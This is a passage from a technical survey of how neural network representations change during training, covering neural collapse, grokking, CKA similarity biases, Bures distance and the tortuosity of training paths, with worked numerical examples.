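Suppose a layer has two features and each class has two inputs. Class A has representations (3, 2) and (1, −2), and class B has (−1, 2) and (−3, −2). The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the between-class variance is 4, all of it along the first feature. Each representation differs from its class mean by 1 in the first feature and 2 in the second, so the within-class variance is $1 + 4 = 5$.

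The simplest collapse measure is the ratio of the two variances, $5/4$. Papyan and colleagues instead computed

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\Sigma_B$. The pseudoinverse inverts a matrix along the directions in which it is nonzero and ignores the rest. Here only the first feature counts, so the result is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 = 0.125$.

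Later in training, class A's points have moved to (2.1, 2) and (1.9, −2), and class B's to (−1.9, 2) and (−2.1, −2).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of variances | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Pseudoinverse measure | 0.125 | 0.00125 |

The pseudoinverse measure falls a hundredfold because the classes are now very tight along the direction that separates them. But the two members of each class are still 4 units apart along the second feature, so the layer has not merged them. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that plain within-class variance penalises a network for variation that its classifier ignores. This is a good reason to use the pseudoinverse when studying classification. The plain ratio is better for finding out whether a layer discards the differences between members of a class.

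### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly starts to generalise. The delay can last tens or hundreds of thousands of steps. Power and colleagues first described grokking in small networks that learned tasks such as modular addition.

*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical definition of grokking. It records when a run first comes within 5% of its best training accuracy and when it first comes within 5% of its best test accuracy. The run grokked if the gap between these two points is longer than the time it took to reach the training point. For example, a run that reaches the training point at epoch 1,000 grokked if it reaches the test point after epoch 2,000.

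Multiplying the initial weights by a larger number could turn steady learning into grokking, and both kinds of run learned the same features. Grokking therefore depends partly on the initial weights as well as on the task. It is useful for studying geometry because it separates fitting the training data from generalising, which usually happen together.

### Two bounds from one variance

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, argue that shrinking within-class variance explains both grokking and the compression phase of the information plane. They divide all representations by the length of the longest one, so that doubling every activation doesn't change the variance. They then consider the within-class variance $v$ over all possible inputs, including those outside the training set.

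Their first bound concerns test error. The classifier confuses one class with another when a representation falls on the wrong side of the boundary between them. If the class mean lies on the correct side at distance $m$ from that boundary, a standard inequality limits the probability of this mistake to

$$\frac{1}{1 + m^2/v}.$$

With $m = 0.3$, the limit is 50% for a variance of 0.09 and 9% for a variance of 0.009. If the mean lies on the wrong side, the limit is 100% whatever the variance, so tight clusters help only if they are in the right places. The bound is also loose when there are many classes, because it adds up the limits for all the wrong classes. With ten classes, the same $m$ and a variance of 0.009, the nine limits of about 9% add up to a limit of 82% on the error rate.

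The second bound concerns surplus information, which is what the representation reveals about the input beyond what it reveals about the label. To keep mutual information finite, Sakamoto and Sato add Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each rescaled feature. They prove that

$$I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y) \le \frac{v}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the noisy representation. With a within-class variance of 0.02 and a noise variance of 0.01, the representation contains at most $0.02/0.02 = 1$ nat of surplus information, or about 1.44 bits. If the variance falls to 0.002, the maximum is 0.1 nats.

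These values depend on the noise, which the researcher chooses, as in the earlier kernel estimates. With a noise variance of 0.001, the same two representations could contain up to 10 nats and 1 nat, respectively.

The upper bound can also fall while the surplus information stays about the same. Suppose that the noise variance is 0.01 and nearly all members of a class share one representation, but about one in 50 lies a distance of 1 away. The within-class variance is 0.02, so the bound is 1 nat. The only surplus information is whether an input is one of the exceptions, which amounts to about 0.1 nats. If the representations instead form a Gaussian cloud with a total variance of 0.002, spread evenly over 100 directions, the bound falls to 0.1 nats, but the surplus information is still about 0.1 nats.

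### Why collapse can lag behind fitting

Building on earlier work by Jacot and colleagues, Sakamoto and Sato also prove that a network trained with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay strength $\lambda$ fits its training data within a time proportional to $1/\eta$, and that its training representations collapse within a time proportional to $1/(\lambda\eta)$. Dividing the weight decay by ten therefore makes the collapse time ten times as long and leaves the fitting time unchanged.

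The delay arises because fitting constrains only the network's output. All training images of one digit must produce nearly the same output, but their representations one layer earlier can still differ in ways that the final weights cancel. Weight decay gradually balances the sizes of the last two weight matrices along each shared direction. The final weights can then no longer cancel large differences, so representations with the same output must lie close together.

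The theorem gives the latest times by which fitting and collapse happen, so it allows a lag between them but does not prove there is one. It assumes squared loss, a smooth activation function and a first layer at least as wide as the number of training examples. Sakamoto and Sato note that the collapse stage does not need these conditions once the network fits the data.

A further theorem bounds the difference between the within-class variances of training images and new images. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training images per class. It is too loose to matter in the main experiment, which has about 100 images per class. With the constants in the proof, the permitted difference exceeds 100, while the rescaled variance can never exceed 1. The argument that collapse carries over to new images therefore depends on the experiments.

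### The experiments

In the main experiment, Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer ReLU network on only 1,000 MNIST images for 300,000 steps, multiplying the initial weights by eight to induce grokking. In a run with a weight decay of 0.01, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was 88% at step 100,000. Plots of individual images show that the test representations were widely scattered when the network first fitted its training data and clustered much more tightly by step 100,000.

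The experiment was repeated with several strengths of weight decay, and the results for each were averaged over five random seeds. At every strength, the within-class variance of the training images fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network fitted the training data. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. The same pattern appeared on FashionMNIST.

The other architectures did not grok. In a convolutional network, the training representations were already tightly clustered when the network first fitted the data, and test accuracy was 94% at step 100,000. Small transformers trained on MNIST and on three text-classification datasets also showed no sudden, delayed jump in test accuracy. On two of the text datasets, test accuracy rose gradually as the variance fell.

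Estimates of surplus information on MNIST and FashionMNIST also fell along with the within-class variance, and they fell earlier with stronger weight decay. Sakamoto and Sato compressed both the images and the representations to four dimensions before estimating mutual information. A second measure of statistical dependence showed a similar pattern. Both measures also fell during training in a ResNet-18 trained normally on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. These results support a link between clustering and the estimates, but the estimated amounts of information are unreliable because some were negative, which is impossible for the true value.

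### Does clustering start before generalisation?

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) found a different order of events in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, where they trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps. Their clustering measure divides the within-class variance of two classes by the squared distance between the class means, then sums this ratio over all pairs. The measure started to fall while the network was still memorising, and dropped sharply when generalisation began.

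Sakamoto and Sato reply that this measure also falls when the class means move apart, which happens as the network fits its training data. They therefore track within-class variance relative to the longest representation, ignoring the distance between classes. Their explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it on modular arithmetic, the task in question. They left that task out because its answers are ordered numbers, which they think makes it closer to regression than classification. That is a weak reason, since Manning-Coe and colleagues train on modular addition as a classification task with 113 classes.

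Sakamoto and Sato's transformer results also count against preferring a single measure. On MNIST, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance followed test accuracy, but the measure without class separation did not. They explain that the class means were still too close together early in training. The measure without class separation is also zero if all inputs share one representation, which would make classification impossible. In the two-class example above, this measure even rises from 0.38 to 0.48, because the longest representation gets shorter while the variance along the second feature stays the same. It is best to plot the within-class variance, the between-class variance and the overall scale separately.

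### From training images to new images

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) measures collapse separately on training and test images, and distinguishes two kinds of collapse on new data. In strong collapse, each new input lands on the point for its correct class, while in weak collapse it lands on one of the class points, possibly the wrong one.

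Strong collapse can't hold for training sets of every size, because we could then use a network trained on ten images to find the best possible label for any new image. Weak collapse is possible in principle, but Hui and colleagues did not find it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Across five datasets and several architectures, within-class variance on test images never became negligible, even when it was close to zero on training images.

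Hui and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. As the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 12,500 to 50,000 images, within-class variance at the end of training fell on test images but rose on training images. Measured only on training images, the better classifier's classes would therefore have appeared less tightly clustered. The rise may reflect when training stopped, since Hui and colleagues expect the training variance to reach zero for every dataset size if training continues indefinitely.

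These results are consistent with the MNIST experiment, in which the variance on new images shrank without disappearing, but they limit what that experiment can explain. Hui and colleagues note that lower variance on test images almost has to accompany lower test error, because widely scattered representations lead to inconsistent decisions. That both fall together in grokking is therefore weak evidence that one causes the other. Han and colleagues also found that a CIFAR-10 classifier kept its accuracy when they prevented its classes from clustering.

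*Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that training a simplified network on well-separated classes leads to both approximate collapse and low test error. Without such conditions, a network can map its training images perfectly onto class points and still classify new images at random.

Many networks in ordinary use don't reach collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and a BERT model on two text datasets, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. The collapse measure on held-out data was within a factor of ten of its value on the training data. Collapse on training data may therefore be a poor guide to collapse on new data mainly when training continues long after the network has stopped making errors on the training data.

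Strong clustering can also make a representation less useful for other tasks. Suppose a network learns to separate animals from objects, and each group collapses to a single point. If each group contains five equally common classes, no classifier using these points can exceed 20% accuracy on the ten classes. Hui and colleagues tested a milder case by fine-tuning checkpoints of networks trained on two broad groups. Checkpoints with more collapse reached lower accuracy on the detailed classes, but they had also trained for longer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of clustering.

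### When the classes are tokens

In a language model, the class of a representation is the next token, not the current one. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) examined whether neural collapse occurs in this setting. Wu and Papyan trained many models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories.

Language modelling meets none of the usual conditions for collapse. The dataset has 29,233 different tokens, but the models have only 64 to 1,024 features, and a layer with $d$ features can hold at most $d+1$ equidistant class means. Class sizes also vary widely, with a mean of about 16,000 examples and a standard deviation of more than 32,000. The models trained for at most ten epochs, so they never came close to zero error.

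The remaining problem is that the same text can have several continuations. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three quarters of these. The model produces one representation for this opening, and it can't lie at both the mean of the comma class and the mean of another class. To predict well, the model has to give the comma a probability of about 75%, and full collapse would prevent that.

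Wu and Papyan found partial collapse. Their measure of within-class variance fell as models became wider and trained for longer, and models with lower values had lower validation loss. The class means spread more evenly in all directions but did not become equally far apart. The classifier's weights did not line up with the class means as they do in image classifiers.

Their variance measure calls for some caution. For each pair of tokens $c$ and $c'$ it is

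$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^4},$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the within-class variance. Wu and Papyan use the fourth power of the distance, instead of the usual square, to give more weight to tokens that are easily confused. This makes the measure depend on scale, so doubling every activation divides it by four. They also report that the class means grew longer with width and training. Some of the apparent collapse may therefore come from larger representations rather than tighter clusters. Repeating the calculation with the squared distance would show how much.

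To separate the effect of collapse from that of model size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the data. Within-class variance explained 19% of the variation in validation loss ($p = 0.0485$), but this result would not remain significant after a standard correction for the seven measures they tested. Two other measures gave much stronger results. How evenly the class means spread out and how often the classifier chose the class with the nearest mean each explained about 49% of the variation.

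*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) later examines why collapse in language models remains incomplete. It derives a minimum spread for each category of tokens, based on how much the context reveals about which member of the category comes next. For example, the context "the day after Monday is" determines which weekday follows, so a good model can't represent all texts that precede a weekday in the same way. If the context revealed nothing about which member came next, this limit would not prevent the category from collapsing.

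Full symmetry would also erase similarities between words, because "cat" would be no closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday" if all class means were equally far apart. Greater collapse therefore does not necessarily improve a language model. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) concerns semantic geometry that appears only temporarily in next-token prediction. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* describes experiments on synthetic data in which such geometry emerges and is then replaced by a symmetric arrangement.

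Rare tokens distort clustering measures, much as rare sequences distort soft entropy. A token that follows only one text in the probe set has a within-class variance of zero. Even if the representations had no relation to the next token, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance would be about 1 with two texts per token and about 99 with 100 texts. The probe set should therefore contain the same number of texts for each token. The analysis should also include a second curve with the token labels shuffled, because only the difference between the two curves reflects clustering by token.

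## Measuring the distance and path between checkpoints

Effective rank, intrinsic dimension and clustering each describe a single checkpoint. Two checkpoints can have the same effective rank even if their representations vary in completely different directions, so the representation may still be changing when its effective rank is constant. To measure the change, researchers compare pairs of checkpoints, and some add up the distances between successive checkpoints to get the length of the representation's path through training.

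### Centred kernel alignment

The most common comparison is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2019, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It starts from the dot products between the centred representations of every pair of inputs. If $X$ and $Y$ are the centred activation matrices of two checkpoints, these products form the tables $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$, and

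$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab}L_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} L_{ab}^2}}.$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. It is 1 if the tables are proportional. Because CKA uses only dot products, it can compare layers of different widths. It is unchanged by rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole cloud, reordering the units, or multiplying every activation by the same number.

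CKA responds to unequal stretching. If a layer's variances change from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (5, 1, 1, 1), as in the first section's example, the CKA between the old and new representations is $8/(2\sqrt{28})$, or 0.76. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that duplicated features also affect CKA. Adding four copies of the first feature changes the dot products exactly as the stretch does, so the CKA is again 0.76.

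A measure that ignored every invertible linear transformation would avoid this, but Kornblith and colleagues showed that it would give the same result for almost every comparison when a layer has more features than there are inputs. This is because a linear transformation can then turn almost any representation of those inputs into any other.

### When a few points or directions decide the score

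Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single input can destroy the similarity. If one of $n$ inputs moves farther and farther away while the rest stay still, the CKA between the old and new representations approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\text{participation ratio}},$$

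where $x$ is the input's original centred representation. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and an input of typical length, the limit is 0.001, although 9,999 representations have not changed.

They also tested this on a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Moving one class's representations away from the others brought the CKA close to zero, even though a single linear classifier could still classify both the original and altered representations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image had the same effect, but only when it was moved very far. They also retrained the network to produce chosen patterns of CKA between its layers, including drawings of a Christmas tree and a goblin. Its accuracy, originally 85.9%, never fell below 85.3%.

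Davari and colleagues made these changes deliberately and acknowledge that some may not arise in ordinary use. But they also cite a natural case, in which a few dominant inputs produced the high similarity that earlier researchers had seen between late layers of large networks.

CKA can also stay high while most of a layer changes. Suppose a language model's layer has one coordinate with variance 1,000 and 999 coordinates with variance 1, as in the earlier example of a massive activation. If training replaces all 999 low-variance coordinates with unrelated ones, the CKA is still about 0.999. The earlier precautions against massive activations apply here too.

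Other similarity measures often disagree, so they don't settle the question. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that popular measures give conflicting answers even on whether networks that differ only in their random initial weights learn similar representations. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and saying what kind of similarity each one captures.

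### Small samples and chance

With too few inputs, ordinary CKA is high even for unrelated representations. The cause is the same as for the participation ratio: the tables include each input's dot product with itself, which is always positive. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. For two unrelated layers with $d$ features each and $n$ inputs, it reduces to

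$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d+n+1}.$$

For layers of 4,096 features, this is 0.80 with 1,000 inputs, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000.

Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with recordings of brain activity from people viewing the same images. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images hardly changed the ordinary CKA. The researchers recommend a debiased version that leaves out each image's comparison with itself. This version was zero for the shuffled recordings and slightly positive for the correctly matched ones.

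*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) explains that the debiased version of CKA corrects for having only a sample of inputs, but not for having only a sample of neurons. This matters more in brain research than in artificial networks, where every unit is available. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA can be completely unbiased.

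The number of features is constant within one training run, but the bias can still change. When a spectrum is uneven, the participation ratio replaces $d$ in the approximation. With 1,000 inputs, the chance level is about 0.50 if both checkpoints have a participation ratio of 1,000, and about 0.01 if both have a participation ratio of 10. When dimension falls during training, the amount by which ordinary CKA overstates similarity therefore changes too.

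Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate the chance level by shuffling the inputs of one representation many times and recomputing the similarity each time. They set a threshold $\tau$ near the top of the resulting scores, usually where only 5% of shuffles exceed it. The calibrated score is $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$ for a raw score $s$ above the threshold and zero otherwise. For example, a raw CKA of 0.9 becomes 0.5 if the threshold is 0.8.

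They applied this calibration to the claim that vision and language models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. Larger models tend to be wider, which raises the chance level. They also have more layers, so a researcher who reports the best match between any two layers has more chances to find a high score. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by whether the models agree on each input's nearest neighbours.

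Two checkpoints of one run easily exceed chance similarity because they share most of their training history, so debiasing the score is more useful than calibrating it against chance. If calibration is used, the shuffling should keep tokens from the same text together, since Gröger and colleagues' guarantees fail for grouped data.

A single score can also hide differences between global and local agreement. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models by correlating their distances between texts. The average correlation between two models was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts but only about 0.10 among close neighbours. This doesn't conflict with the result from Gröger and colleagues, who asked how agreement changes with capability.

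### Distances that add up

Measuring a path requires a distance for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. $\sqrt{1-\text{CKA}}$ meets this requirement, but $1-\text{CKA}$ does not. For example, if the table of dot products turns by 45 degrees and then by another 45 degrees in the same direction, $1-\text{CKA}$ gives each step a length of 0.29 but gives a direct distance of 1.

Another option is the Procrustes distance, which rotates one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) show in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* that with few inputs the rotation overfits, which makes very different representations appear closer than they are. In one hard case they constructed, doubling the number of units required doubling the number of inputs to keep the same accuracy.

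Xiong and colleagues instead divide each representation's centred table of dot products by its number of units, then subtract one table from the other. The square of the resulting distance does have an unbiased estimator, and its error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension of the input space. But the distance counts doubling every activation as movement between checkpoints, and the usual resampling method for error bars is unreliable when the true distance is close to zero, as it often is between neighbouring checkpoints.

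### Covariance states and Bures distance

Krishnagopal compares the covariance matrices of checkpoints instead. She divides each covariance matrix by its trace, so that the total variance is 1:

$$\rho = \frac{H^{\top}H}{\mathrm{Tr}(H^{\top}H)},$$

where $H$ is the centred activation matrix. She calls $\rho$ the state of the representation. Its eigenvalues are the shares of variance that go into the effective rank, but the state also records the directions in which the variance lies.

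The Bures distance between two states $\rho$ and $\sigma$ is

$$d_B(\rho,\sigma) = \sqrt{2 - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma\sqrt{\rho}}}.$$

If the states have the same principal directions, with shares $p_i$ and $q_i$, this simplifies to

$$d_B = \sqrt{2 - 2\sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical states and $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, for states with no variance in common directions.

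Bures distance between covariance states differs from CKA in what it ignores. The table compares them for large samples.

| Change between two checkpoints | CKA | Bures distance |
|---|---|---|
| All activations double | 1 | 0 |
| Two features with 90% and 10% of the variance swap places | 1 | 0.89 |
| Variances change from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (5, 1, 1, 1) | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| The inputs exchange representations at random | About 0 | 0 |

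The last row shows a serious limitation. A covariance matrix doesn't record which input produced which representation, so the state can stay the same while the network completely rearranges its inputs within the same cloud. CKA would detect this, but it would miss the swap of the two features because the swap is a rotation.

### Quantum Fisher information

The name "quantum Fisher information" comes from physics, where a matrix with non-negative eigenvalues that add up to 1 describes the state of a quantum system. A covariance matrix divided by its trace has the same mathematical form, so the same formulas apply even though the networks are not quantum systems.

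Quantum Fisher information is the local form of Bures distance. Suppose the state depends on some adjustable quantities $\phi$, such as the position or size of an object in the input images. For a small change $\delta$ in these quantities,

$$d_B^2 \approx \tfrac14\,\delta^{\top}F\delta,$$

where $F$ is the quantum Fisher information matrix. For a state with shares $p$ and $1-p$ along fixed directions, the information about $p$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, the same as for a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. Raising $p$ by 0.01 therefore moves the state by about 0.010 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.017 at $p=0.9$.

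Krishnagopal used this to find out which parts of the input a representation responds to. She trained small networks on inputs with eight random coordinates, where the signs of the first two alone determined the class. She then slightly stretched one coordinate at a time across all the test inputs and measured how far the state moved. Before training, the two relevant coordinates accounted for 0.220 of the total sensitivity, close to the 0.25 expected if all eight mattered equally. After training, they accounted for 0.931.

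A simpler measure, the size of the change in the activations, reached 0.841, so quantum Fisher information improved on it only moderately. Stretching a coordinate also never changes its sign, so it never changes the correct answer. The high value therefore shows that the representation responds to these coordinates, not that the network uses this variation to classify. Krishnagopal likewise describes the measure as one of sensitivity rather than causation.

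She repeated the test with dSprites, a set of simple computer-drawn shapes with known size, rotation and position. Size accounted for nearly all the sensitivity of networks that classified size. In networks that classified horizontal position, that factor's share of the sensitivity was 0.724, and the corresponding share for vertical position was 0.728.

### Path length and tortuosity

The path length is the sum of the Bures distances between successive checkpoints. The displacement is the distance from the first checkpoint to the last. Tortuosity is the path length divided by the displacement, so it is 1 for a direct path.

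Suppose a representation has two features, and their shares of the variance go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) and then to (0.6, 0.4).

| From | To | Bures distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.46 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.36 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.10 |

The path length is 0.82 and the displacement is 0.10, which gives a tortuosity of about 8.2. Without the middle checkpoint, the tortuosity would be exactly 1. If the representation instead ended at (0.7, 0.3), the path length would fall by only 13%, to 0.72, but the displacement would double, so the tortuosity would fall to 3.5. The two lengths are therefore worth reporting separately.

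### Harder tasks, longer paths

Krishnagopal's main result is that tortuosity increases with the number of input factors a network must combine. In a parity task of order $k$, the network must determine whether an even or odd number of the first $k$ coordinates are positive. The two answers are equally common in every task, and knowing fewer than $k$ of the signs does not help predict the answer. She trained ten networks on each task and recorded the state of a 32-unit hidden layer after every update.

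| Order | Updates to reach 75% accuracy | Tortuosity at 75% accuracy | After 20 updates | After 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.014 | 1.178 | 1.270 |
| 2 | 22.7 | 1.723 | 1.711 | 2.878 |
| 3 | 31.9 | 1.872 | 1.804 | 3.152 |
| 4 | 175.3 | 4.177 | 1.970 | 5.142 |

The comparison at equal accuracy is of limited use because the order-one networks reached 75% accuracy after about two updates, and a path of one or two steps is almost bound to be direct. Comparing the networks after equal numbers of updates avoids this problem, and tortuosity still rises with order.

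However, much of the difference appears before the networks have learned the harder tasks. After 20 updates, tortuosity already rises with task order from 1.178 to 1.970, although the order-four networks needed about 175 updates to reach 75% accuracy. The longer path at that stage can't reflect a finished order-four computation, but it may come from searching without a clear signal or from fitting individual training examples. One could test this by adding random errors to the labels of an order-one task to make it slow to learn. If those networks also took winding paths, tortuosity would reflect difficulty rather than the number of factors combined.

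The result extends to image networks. On dSprites, the task was the parity of up to three visual factors, and mean tortuosity rose from 3.01 to 4.93 to 7.13 as the number of factors increased from one to three. Krishnagopal also placed three CIFAR-10 photographs side by side and asked for the parity of the number of animals among the first one, two or three. At checkpoints with about 70% accuracy, tortuosity rose from 1.54 to 4.41 to 8.13. Tortuosity increased with parity order in all ten dSprites runs and all five CIFAR-10 runs. But in one order-one CIFAR-10 run, the path length and displacement were both 1.277, as they must be when a path has a single step, so the difference in training length affects this comparison too.

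### Predicting drift and shortening the path

Krishnagopal also asked whether tortuosity predicts how stable a representation will be. She trained 30 networks on each of four tasks for 180 epochs and measured drift, or how far the state moved in 30 more epochs. Among networks trained on the same task, each additional standard deviation of tortuosity was associated with about 0.87 standard deviations more drift. Displacement was not significantly related to drift.

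Persistence could explain part of this, since a network that is still moving quickly at epoch 180 has probably taken a longer path already and will probably move further afterward. The distance covered in the last 30 epochs would be a stronger baseline than displacement. Tortuosity also predicted, with a coefficient of 0.51, how far the state moved when Krishnagopal added small random changes to the final weights, and this result is less open to the persistence objection.

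Gowda and Mittal found a related association using rank instead of distance. Of the networks whose rank collapsed and recovered, 83% reached a very low loss, compared with 27% of the others.

Finally, Krishnagopal built an optimiser that shortens the path. It estimates how far each parameter change would move the representation, and favours changes that lower the loss with little movement. At matched accuracy, its mean tortuosity was 1.90, compared with 2.66 for Adam, a standard optimiser, and 2.08 for plain gradient descent. An optimiser that instead limits changes in the network's outputs had a mean of 1.99, not significantly different from 1.90. In a separate test with equal numbers of updates and the same limit on their size, the new optimiser took a clearly shorter path than the output-based one.

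The new method needed about 66 steps to reach the target accuracy, while Adam needed 47, and the networks it trained were no more accurate. Krishnagopal does not claim that direct paths are better. A next step is to test whether networks trained this way drift less afterwards, which would show whether the link between tortuosity and stability is causal.

### Limits of the path measurements

All these networks are small. The optimiser experiments used a network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and let its parameters change in only 24 to 48 directions. The other paths come from layers of 32 units, while many language models have layers more than a hundred times wider.

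The measurements also depend on the network's coordinates. Krishnagopal tested this by multiplying individual units by fixed factors between 0.5 and 2 and adjusting the next layer to compensate. Tortuosity changed by only 2.4% on average, but she used the same factors at every checkpoint. If scales change during training, the state moves even if the network's function stays the same. For example, a change from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (5, 1, 1, 1) moves the state by 0.39, more than the average displacement of 0.29 in the order-one parity networks at 75% accuracy.

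Sampling noise can lengthen the measured path at every step. Suppose a 32-unit layer has equal variances and doesn't change, but a researcher measures it on 600 new inputs at each checkpoint. Sampling differences alone would then produce a Bures distance of about 0.17 per step, or a path length of about 30 over 180 steps. Krishnagopal avoids this by using the same inputs at every checkpoint. The longest average path in the table of parity tasks was only 4.6, so keeping the inputs fixed is essential here.

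Training noise lengthens the measured path even when the probe set is fixed. If a network's state wanders randomly, its path length grows in proportion to the number of steps, but its displacement grows only with the square root of that number. A hundred random steps therefore give a tortuosity of about 10, and keeping every tenth checkpoint reduces it to about 3. Krishnagopal's values also fell when she used fewer checkpoints, from 2.05 to 1.71 in one set of order-four networks, although the ranking of the tasks stayed the same. Tortuosity is thus comparable only between runs with the same checkpoint spacing.

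The full ranking appeared in all ten runs with Bures distance, in nine with the CKA-based distance $\sqrt{1-\text{CKA}}$, and in eight with the simple difference between covariance states. The result therefore depends little on the choice of Bures distance, which is mainly a mathematical convenience.

### Paths through predictions

Another approach is to track a network's predictions instead of its hidden layers. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (*PNAS*, 2024) does this for networks trained on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, which varied in architecture, size, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and initial weights. The researchers saved about 70 checkpoints per run, which gave them 151,407 models to compare.

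For each model, they recorded the probabilities it gave to the ten classes for each of 50,000 training images. They then compared models using the Bhattacharyya distance:

$$d = -\,\text{average over images of } \ln\sum_c\sqrt{p_c q_c},$$

where $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the two models' probabilities for class $c$. The sum is the one in the simplified Bures formula, with probabilities in place of shares of variance. For one image with two classes, predictions of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) are 0.11 apart.

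Because networks learn at different speeds, comparing them at the same epoch would exaggerate their differences. The researchers therefore compared the models' paths at equal progress, which they measured along the shortest route from "ignorance", where every class has the same probability, to "truth", where the correct class has a probability of 1.

To see the paths, they placed all the models in a space that preserves the distances between them. Some coordinates of this space contribute negatively to squared distance because the Bhattacharyya distance does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Although the predictions have 450,000 dimensions, the first three coordinates preserved 76% of the distance structure and the first 50 preserved 98%. On CIFAR-10 test images, the values were 63% and 95%. A smaller study of 792 models trained on ImageNet gave 84% and 96%.

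Architecture had the largest effect on the path, followed by the optimiser and batch size. A larger residual network followed nearly the same path as a smaller one but made more progress in the same number of updates. Networks first trained on random labels soon joined the common path. However, the weights themselves did not lie in a low-dimensional space across runs with different initial weights.

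Some of this similarity is expected, since nearly all the networks start close to ignorance and most end close to truth. The researchers tested this using artificial data with equal variance in every direction. When the networks started near ignorance, ten coordinates still preserved 87% of the structure. The researchers concluded that both the common starting point and the structure of real data keep the paths low-dimensional. They also suggested that networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard images last.

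Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, followed up by studying linear models, which compute predictions directly from pixels or fixed image features. Although these models did not fit the data perfectly, their paths were similar to those of deep networks. Coordinates computed from the linear models alone also represented the deep networks fairly well.

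For linear regression, the reason is simple enough to calculate. Gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ reduces the error along each principal direction of the data separately. If the direction's eigenvalue is $\lambda_i$, the fraction of the error left after $T$ steps is

$$(1-\alpha\lambda_i)^T.$$

Mao and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues shrink by a constant factor from one direction to the next, as they roughly do for many images, texts and sounds. Suppose the first eigenvalue is 1, each one is $e$ times smaller than the one before, and the learning rate is 0.5. After 100 steps, the error along the first direction has vanished, but about 40% remains along the fifth and more than 99% along the tenth, so the predictions have moved in only a few directions.

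In their analysis, the paths have fewer dimensions when the eigenvalues fall faster, when the initial weights are small compared with the weights that generate the correct answers, and when training is shorter. The mathematics covers linear models and related methods, so it explains deep networks only by analogy.

The linear models have no hidden layers that could learn features, yet their predictions follow much the same path, so two networks can share a path through predictions without having similar representations. For the same reason, the common path doesn't contradict Krishnagopal's results. She compared hidden layers across different tasks, while the *PNAS* study compared the outputs of different networks trained on the same task.

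## Measuring Fisher information and the local learning coefficient

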